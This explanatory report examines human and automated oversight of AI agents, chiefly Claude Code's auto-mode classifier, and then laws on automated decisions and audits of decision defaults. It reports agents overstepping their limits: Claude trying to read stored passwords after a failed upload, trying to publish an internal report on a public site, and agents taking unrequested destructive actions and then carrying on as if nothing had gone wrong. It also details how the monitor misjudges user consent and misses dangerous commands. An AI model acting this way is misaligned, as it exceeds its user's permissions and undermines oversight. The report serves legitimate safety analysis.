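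Under the automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, the agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without review, since the user can usually inspect and reverse those edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It first runs a quick pass that favours blocking, then a slower pass on anything the first one flagged.

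The second pass makes the check less annoying but also less safe. In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, adding it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it also lowered the catch rate from about 93% to 83%.

timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a tutorial by a Taiwanese developer, describes what a block looks like. Claude failed to upload an article and suspected that the computer was using the wrong account. It then tried to look through the stored passwords, and the check stopped it. Claude gave timwei two commands to run instead, and the upload worked.

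After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the model that now reviews actions returns no verdict, for example because it timed out, Claude Code still denies the action by default.

### How the default changed

Before March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of every file edit and command unless the user had chosen otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default safe but said it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic made auto mode available as an option on the Team plan in March and added it to the Pro plan in May.

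On August 7, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise customers, and developers using Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, kept manual prompts at first so administrators could review the change. Version 2.1.283 then made auto mode the default for them too. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) also reports this change, and timwei dates the update to September 25.

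| Who is using it | How a new session starts now | Since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Auto mode | August 14, 2026 |
| Enterprise plan, Anthropic's API, and cloud providers | Auto mode | Version 2.1.283 (late September 2026) |
| Scripted runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms | Manual mode | No change |
| Older models that auto mode doesn't support | Manual mode | No change |

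Users can still choose another mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off for their organisation. On October 22, Anthropic said that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude Code's settings files still use the value `default` for Manual mode, which is now confusing.

Besides changing permissions, the new mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who accepts the default therefore gets fewer chances to reject a command or to correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

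### People against the check

Anthropic's main evidence is a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

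People stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people stopped 6 that the check allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
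| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, and people caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. People seem to have had particular trouble with the commands the check missed. An organisation that kept the prompts as a second safeguard would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and its staff would still have had to answer all the other prompts.

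People also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. Anthropic attributes this kind of decline to approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain some of the decline.

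Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side stopped in this test, so the comparison leaves out false overrides. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that auto mode doesn't get its high score by blocking nearly everything, although Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

The setting probably made people look worse than they would at work. They weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% of surveyed practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers also had no inside knowledge of the project. Someone who has worked on a project for a year may know that a folder with a dull name holds the only copy of the customer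 records.

On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones are often less obvious. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Only a very large correction would bring 13.6% close to 89%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people can leave it running for longer, so it has an interest in this result. Specialists it commissioned to attack the check usually failed to get past it, but Willison (2026), an independent developer, wants more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

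Anthropic's advice is more cautious than its headline. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. In March, it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checked every action. The 52 real cases support that caution. The check missed about nine of them. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused the action, which shows that people working on real projects do catch some dangerous commands, though nobody knows what share.

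### What users did under the old default

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Like a low override rate, a high approval rate doesn't prove careless review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else approves 99.9%.

Other figures are more direct evidence that people were avoiding the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. By June, about half of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command run without approval.

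A developer who used to bypass all checks is safer with auto mode, while one who read every prompt on a sensitive project may be less safe. The new default probably helps the first group more than it harms the second, because the second group seems small and can switch back if they notice the change. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules while it is on, so the commands they covered go to the classifier too.

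Developers describe similar habits. In Salerno's survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default, though these answers could overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed for the same study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

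Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, perhaps because people who take more risks also run into more incidents. A training course on the dangers of coding agents may therefore do little to make developers review actions more closely.

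Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. The agent did something unrequested that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing actions themselves on high-stakes systems, so the manual group may have included more dangerous work. That could explain some or all of the gap even if the automated check were no better than a human reviewer.

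The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. A rate of 6.3% would mean about six sessions with serious harm under manual approval, while 2.4% would mean about seven under auto mode, slightly more despite the lower rate. Auto mode sessions can run longer, so they may well trigger more flags. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do damage, which makes a low rate per session more impressive. Without the number of sessions in each group, the comparison is only weak support for auto mode. The case for it rests mostly on the test with the 1,053 testers.

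### Reviewing plans

The testers saw one command at a time, in a long series of mostly harmless ones, so this doesn't show that people are bad at every kind of review. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts editing, and users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it comes before the work starts and is written in ordinary language. A developer who asked for a login page can tell whether the plan describes one. The 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one. The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and many users who clicked it probably just wanted something done differently.

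Developers seem to watch mostly for the agent going in the wrong direction. In Wu's survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51% because it had changed more than they asked for, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Plan approval is much better suited to catching a misunderstood task than a risky command.

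A plan also can't include what the agent improvises later. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer could have read the original plan carefully and found nothing wrong. The automated check blocked the attempt to publish and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

The automated check has a different weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not intend to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can fully solve this, because sometimes nothing the user wrote shows what they meant.

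This is a good reason to keep asking people some questions. A user can answer "Did you mean the shared copy as well?" far more easily than "Is this command safe?". The 6 out of 116 result isn't evidence against such questions, because the testers had no intentions of their own about the planted command. In Wu's survey, 57% of developers wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Auto mode instead nudges Claude away from clarifying questions, although Claude can still ask the user after a block.

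Writing rules in advance may not replace these questions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote rules beforehand about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than either alternative. Most of the people who wrote rules had set most of them to "ask", so they still had to decide during the work, and they usually said yes.

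### Showing what an action will do

The approval prompt could also be more informative. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, but the prompt doesn't mention that the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on cases like this one. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

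| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

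The last version puts the user's instruction at the top and a sentence about the overall effect just above the buttons. For the auditor's file, that sentence states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows. It doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by another 8 points after adjustment, but the interval ran from a drop of 20 points to a rise of 4, so this further drop could be due to chance. The new arrangement didn't seem to help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

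Even the plain prompt had a catch rate of 45% here, much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The people and tasks were different, and so was the share of unsafe requests. Half of the requests here were unsafe, so nobody had time to get used to approving requests.

At work, unsafe requests are much rarer, and using the better prompt for everything would take a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are unsafe and these rates still hold, which is optimistic. With the short description, reviewers stop four or five of the 10, wrongly refuse about 80 harmless requests, and spend four and a half hours. With the consequence summary, they stop seven or eight, wrongly refuse about 140, and spend more than nine hours. The extra time could be worthwhile for payments or messages to outsiders, where a mistake can do serious harm, but hardly for every test run. The summary also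 has to be correct. In a separate test, the software that tracks where files come from detected 89% of violations, and the prompt doesn't show reviewers the ones it misses.

### Actions that a user can undo

An agent needs less supervision if its mistakes are easy to reverse. Among the cases Zhong and colleagues collected where the outcome was known, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully repair, 29% took substantial work to repair, and only 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute, so these figures probably overstate how often mistakes are hard to reverse in ordinary use.

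Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports. In 31, they saw an approval prompt that didn't tell them enough. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but runs whatever is in that file. These counts can't show which arrangement is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions ran under each.

As an alternative, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it, and the user reviews the remaining changes at the end. The agent still needs the user's approval before opening sensitive files, such as a private key, because nobody can undo a leak.

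On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold and the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the system. Users also had fewer requests to answer.

This replaces many small reviews with one larger review, and the experiment didn't test how well people do it. A user who clicks through 50 prompts might also accept 50 changed files at once. There is a little evidence that people would do better with the larger review. In Wu's survey, developers who looked at line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. They may just be more careful people. Reviewing code carefully in general made no clear difference, since 61% of those who did often approved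 some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

Undoing is also limited to changes on the computer itself. The file system can restore a deleted folder, but it can't take back an email or a payment, so those actions still need a check before they happen.

### Keeping a record

When an agent shows fewer approval prompts, its user depends more on a record to find out what it did. Only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited their agents' actions. In Salerno's survey, 67% of respondents said they checked an agent's reasoning, logs or steps, but that may mean glancing at the screen while the agent works.

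A record of commands, like an approval prompt, may not show everything a command does. "Build the project" looks the same in a log whether or not the build also copied a password. A useful log would list the files the agent read and changed, and where it sent data. The agent's own account is a poor substitute. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

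Users also need a record of the automated check. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), warns that people may struggle to verify oversight that AI companies have handed to AI systems. Claude Code users see when the check blocks an action, but a dangerous action it wrongly allows looks like any other step. To find those mistakes, someone has to review a random sample of the allowed actions.

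## When does the law treat a decision as made by a machine?

Most commands that a coding agent runs affect only its user's own work. But when software helps to refuse a loan or reject a job applicant, the person affected may have legal rights that depend on whether a human made the decision. Under several laws, an organisation has fewer duties if a person reviews the decision than if the software decides alone, so it matters how much the reviewer must do for the decision to count as human.

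### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

The leading interpretation is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) from the CJEU, the EU's highest court, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. The court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes the right. A decision is exempt if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation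 must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities partly answer this. As Burns Media's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making* explains, a rubber-stamp approval doesn't count as human involvement under the guidelines. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

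### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. The agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

On that view, neither company would have had to explain the result. SCHUFA hadn't taken a decision, and the lender that had taken one didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be the decision.

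The CJEU said that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision, which the court read broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. The decision must be based solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's calculation was. It must also affect the person significantly, which the score did because, according to the German court, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

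This reasoning largely avoids the question of what a bank employee does with the score. If the score is already the decision, an employee who looks at it afterwards can't make it less automated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment this way, as covering scores that humans follow in almost every case.

The ruling's scope is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and a bank that treated the score as one factor among ten might not meet the test. The same score could then count as a decision or as mere information depending on how the client uses it, and the agency couldn't tell which from its own records.

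It is also unclear whether the ruling covers a company that scores its own applicants. The CJEU worried that people would lose protection when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. A company that does both has all the information, so this loss of protection doesn't arise. If the ruling doesn't cover such a company, whether its decisions are solely automated would depend mainly on what its reviewers do.

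Regulators have since applied the ruling. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian decision from September 2025 about an energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later without human involvement. The supplier could rely on the contract exception, although the regulator reprimanded it for explaining too little. The credit agency KSV1870, which had supplied the score, could not rely on the exception because it had no contract with the customer. It may no longer calculate scores about that customer for automated decisions without consent. In the same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for rejecting credit card applications automatically and answering questions about them with boilerplate.

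The CJEU ruled on the subject again in February 2025, in a case described in *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the dispute was about what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved" and how to protect trade secrets. The court required an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and a formula alone would not be enough.

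### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, both criticized the Commission, saying it wanted to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions.

The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted that part. The Council's explanatory note of April 17, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but makes the contract exception easier to use. An automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The change has some merit because a person could make almost any decision given enough time, so under a strict reading of "necessary"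 the exception would almost never apply. But the change would also let a company skip human review mainly because review is expensive.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* doesn't mention Article 22 among the main points. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can start after that. For now, the original Article 22 applies.

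### The UK's replacement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The new rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took full effect on February 5, 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards."

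An organisation can now take significant decisions automatically on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about the decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. As Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes, stricter rules apply to special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

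The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The *Data Protection Act 2018* now applies nearly the same test to the police and other law enforcement bodies, but only for decisions with adverse effects. In both versions, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

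The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on March 31, 2026. The consultation closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026). In June, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described the text as a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

Putting together the new definition, the European guidelines and the ICO's longer-standing advice on AI, a reviewer's involvement is meaningful if:

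- the reviewer looks at the case before the decision takes effect, since a review after a complaint is one of the safeguards and comes too late to be part of the original decision;
- the reviewer has the authority to reach a different result;
- the reviewer understands what the output means and when it is likely to be wrong;
- the reviewer can see the underlying data and other relevant facts, as well as the score;
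- the reviewer weighs up the recommendation in each case and doesn't apply it as a matter of routine.

An organisation can show that it meets the first four conditions with process diagrams, job descriptions, training records and screenshots. The fifth depends on how people behave, and organisations probably fail it most often. In its recruitment findings, for example, the ICO treated rejections as automated when managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. None of these tests requires a catch rate, although it would be the most direct evidence that a reviewer makes a difference.

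### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead bases its duties mainly on what a system is for. Its high-risk category includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Systems that don't materially influence a decision are exempt, unless they profile people.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

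For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watch list, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

Knowing about automation bias may not reduce it by much. The analysts in the coin-flip trial recalled most of their decisions accurately and still followed the agent. A provider could meet much of Article 14 with a clear screen and an override button that nobody presses. The requirement for effective oversight should rule that out, but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Regulators and standards bodies will have to decide what "effective" means.

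These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Council adopted an amending law on June 29 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

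### California and Canada

California's privacy regulator has issued rules on using "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use it for such decisions must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules apply to for-profit businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and to smaller ones that either trade in the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

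California's rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. The rules define that involvement more precisely than EU law does. A person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request, and let them opt out. It can sometimes offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out.

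An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped that part after businesses objected that it was too broad. The final rules therefore don't cover a recommendation that strongly influences a careful reviewer.

Federal departments in Canada have had to comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since April 2020. The directive covers systems that assist a human decision-maker as well as those that replace one. After a revision in June 2025, departments had until June 24, 2026, to make existing systems meet the new requirements.

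A department fills in a questionnaire that gives its system an impact score as a percentage of the maximum. Each quarter of the scale is one level:

| Level | Impact score | Typical effect of a decision | Can the system decide alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | 26% to 50% | Likely to be reversible, short-term | Yes |
| III | 51% to 75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | No, a person must make the final decision |
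| IV | 76% to 100% | Irreversible and permanent | No, a person must make the final decision |

This routes whole systems, rather than single cases, by stakes and reversibility. Its weakness is that the department scores its own system, although it has to publish the result.

### One clerk under five rules

Suppose Ines, a clerk at a large private employer, reviews job applications. Software recommends either rejecting each applicant or inviting them to an interview. Ines accepts 98% of the recommendations and spends 20 seconds on each. The Canadian directive doesn't cover private employers, so in the last row she does the same work in a federal benefits office.

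| Rule | Does it apply to Ines's reviews? | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, because she seems to apply the output routinely | The employer needs one of the three exceptions, and safeguards |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably, for the same reason | The employer may continue, with safeguards, unless it uses special category data without meeting the stricter conditions |
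| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, however carefully she works | From December 2027, the system must allow effective oversight, and the employer must give Ines training, authority and support |
| California's rules | Probably, because she has little time to analyse anything else | From January 2027, applicants get notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or appeal, with some exceptions |
| Canada's directive | Yes, because the system assists her | At levels III and IV, the department must show that Ines really makes the final decision |

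The "probably" in three rows is based more on the 20 seconds than on the 98%, which could just mean the software is good. At 250 words a minute, Ines can read about 80 words in 20 seconds, far fewer than most CVs contain.

The acceptance rate also does not show which recommendations she changes. Suppose that in the benefits office only 50 of 1,000 recommendations are refusals, and that all 20 of her changes turn a refusal into a payment. She then overturns 40% of the refusals, and it would be hard to argue that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. If all 20 changes are instead to recommended approvals, she accepts every recommended refusal. A regulator who wants to apply the SCHUFA reasoning should therefore ask how often reviewers accept unfavourable recommendations, as well as asking for the overall acceptance rate.

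Who produces the recommendation would also matter. If a separate company calculates scores for its own purposes, as SCHUFA did, and the employer rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the score itself may count as the decision, and giving Ines more time wouldn't help the employer's case much. If the employer rents software and runs it on its own applicants, her conduct is more likely to determine whether the law treats the decision as made by a machine.

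### Can a human-review rule make things worse?

Laws that depend on whether a human is involved give organisations a reason to employ someone like Ines. In Britain, if her involvement counts as meaningful, applicants lose the specific safeguards for automated decisions, although general privacy and discrimination law still protects them. Her involvement may leave them no better off than the software alone would. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observed in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many discrimination risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, because people may follow the computer's advice.

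In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting wrong predictions and correcting for bias. He also argues that the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who checks the system. On this view, weak oversight is worse than none, because it gives false reassurance and removes pressure to fix or abandon the system.

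The first step of Green's argument fits the evidence on catch rates fairly well, although reviewers do better at some tasks than at others. The second is harder to test because it depends on what the government would have done without the reviewer. The oversight rule did harm if the government would otherwise have dropped the system, but even a poor reviewer would have helped if the government would have run it with no one checking, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. Green's argument is strongest for controversial systems that a legislature would reject without the promise of human review.

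A human reviewer can also end up with the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping, but a control panel light suggested that the valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. If her employer's targets leave Ines only 20 seconds for a review and she approves a discriminatory rejection, she is in a similar position. The employer can point out that she was free to disagree.

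Elish's account is based on a few well-known accidents, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. A reviewer who had the time, information and authority to catch an error but didn't bother to look still deserves some of the blame. The GDPR partly addresses this shift of blame by placing its duties on the organisation, not the employee, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining Ines.

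Green would require an agency, before deployment, to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it. Ines's employer could gather such evidence by taking past applications with agreed answers, adding some wrong recommendations to them, and comparing the number of errors with and without her review.

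Even her acceptance rate would be informative if someone knew the software's error rate. If 5% of its recommendations are wrong and she changes only 2%, she catches at most 40% of the errors, so an employer would be wrong to claim that she catches most of them.

This kind of test has limits. Reviewers may be more alert during a trial, especially if it contains more errors than they see at work, and the results become outdated when the model or the workload changes. Many hiring decisions also have no agreed answer. These are reasons to repeat the test on live cases and to treat a good result with some caution. A bad result would still be informative, because reviewers who miss most planted errors when they know someone is watching are unlikely to do better in their normal work.

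Another reply is to make fewer rights depend on the reviewer's involvement. Canada's directive applies whether the software assists or decides, so a department can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The drawback is that a careful office with a simple advisory tool has to do the paperwork too. But the approach removes the incentive to hire someone mainly to click "accept", and courts don't have to decide how many seconds of attention make a decision human.

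## How can an organisation see what its defaults are doing?

To find out whether reviewers like Ines make a difference, an employer first has to know which settings they work under. In Dana's housing claim, the vendor, a city administrator and Omar each controlled some of the settings, and none would have seen the whole set.

### An inventory of defaults

An inventory has one entry for each setting that determines what happens when nobody intervenes. Suppose an online lender gets 10,000 loan applications a month, and a model estimates each applicant's chance of missing payments. The software approves the 8,000 applications with the lowest risk and sends the other 2,000 to loan officers. One entry in the lender's inventory might look like this:

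| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Setting | If the estimated chance of missed payments is above 15%, the decision box starts at "decline" |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Reason | In 2025, loans with a risk above 15% lost more than they earned |
| Last changed | March 2, 2026, from 20% to 15% |
| If nobody acts | The decline becomes final after 48 hours and a letter goes out |
| Steps to override | Open the file, select "approve", write a reason and get a team leader's approval (about six minutes) |
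| Steps to accept | None |
| People affected | About 1,200 applicants a month, including 400 whose box would have started at "approve" before March |

Writing the reason down lets people check it. Here the reason doesn't quite support the change. Loans above 15% may have lost money overall only because of those above 20%, which the old setting already declined. The lender needed the figures for loans between 15% and 20%.

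The two rows on steps show that when an officer doubts a decline, changing it takes six minutes and keeping it takes no time. Somebody should time a real override, because the manual may leave out a step. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a list of questions for checking hiring software against the EU's AI Act, also suggests asking whether reviewers can override any output or only certain exceptions, and how the software logs overrides.

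A complete inventory can still be wrong. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested automatic checks on records of decisions. A basic format check accepted a record that named no rule, no limits and no way to challenge the decision. Stricter checks rejected that record but passed one in which Brandes had rewritten a dissenting vote as agreement. The lender should therefore compare each entry with the software's own change log, which the owner of the setting doesn't write.

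### Two lenders with a 2% override rate

The inventory doesn't show what reviewers do with the settings. The easiest figure to get is the override rate, and a low one can mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose two lenders each review 10,000 recommendations a year, and reviewers at each change 200 of them:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
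| Wrong recommendations that reviewers change | 170 | 150 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers change | 30 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 85% | 15% |
| False override rate | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 60 | 900 |

Lender A has an accurate model and attentive reviewers, while Lender B has neither. A manager who examined only the 200 changes would hardly notice the difference, because 85% of them were right at Lender A and 75% at Lender B. The difference is clearer in the 9,800 recommendations that reviewers accepted, where a random sample of 300 should contain about one error at Lender A and 26 at Lender B.

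Logs can give a quicker hint. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and the median review time with the time available. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is too strong for a small number of cases, which may contain no errors. Review times can also mislead, since a reviewer may leave a file open over lunch.

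A high override rate is no better as evidence, because reviewers may be replacing correct outputs with wrong ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends interpreting correction rates alongside the reasons for rejecting outputs and the time spent on review, and examining individual cases closely.

### Deciding a random sample again

To find the errors that reviewers accepted, the lender can have an experienced officer decide a random sample of cases again from the original documents, without seeing the model's recommendation or the first decision. The lender draws the sample from everything the system produced, including the outputs that nobody reviewed. Where the two decisions differ, a third person works out which was right, without knowing which came first.

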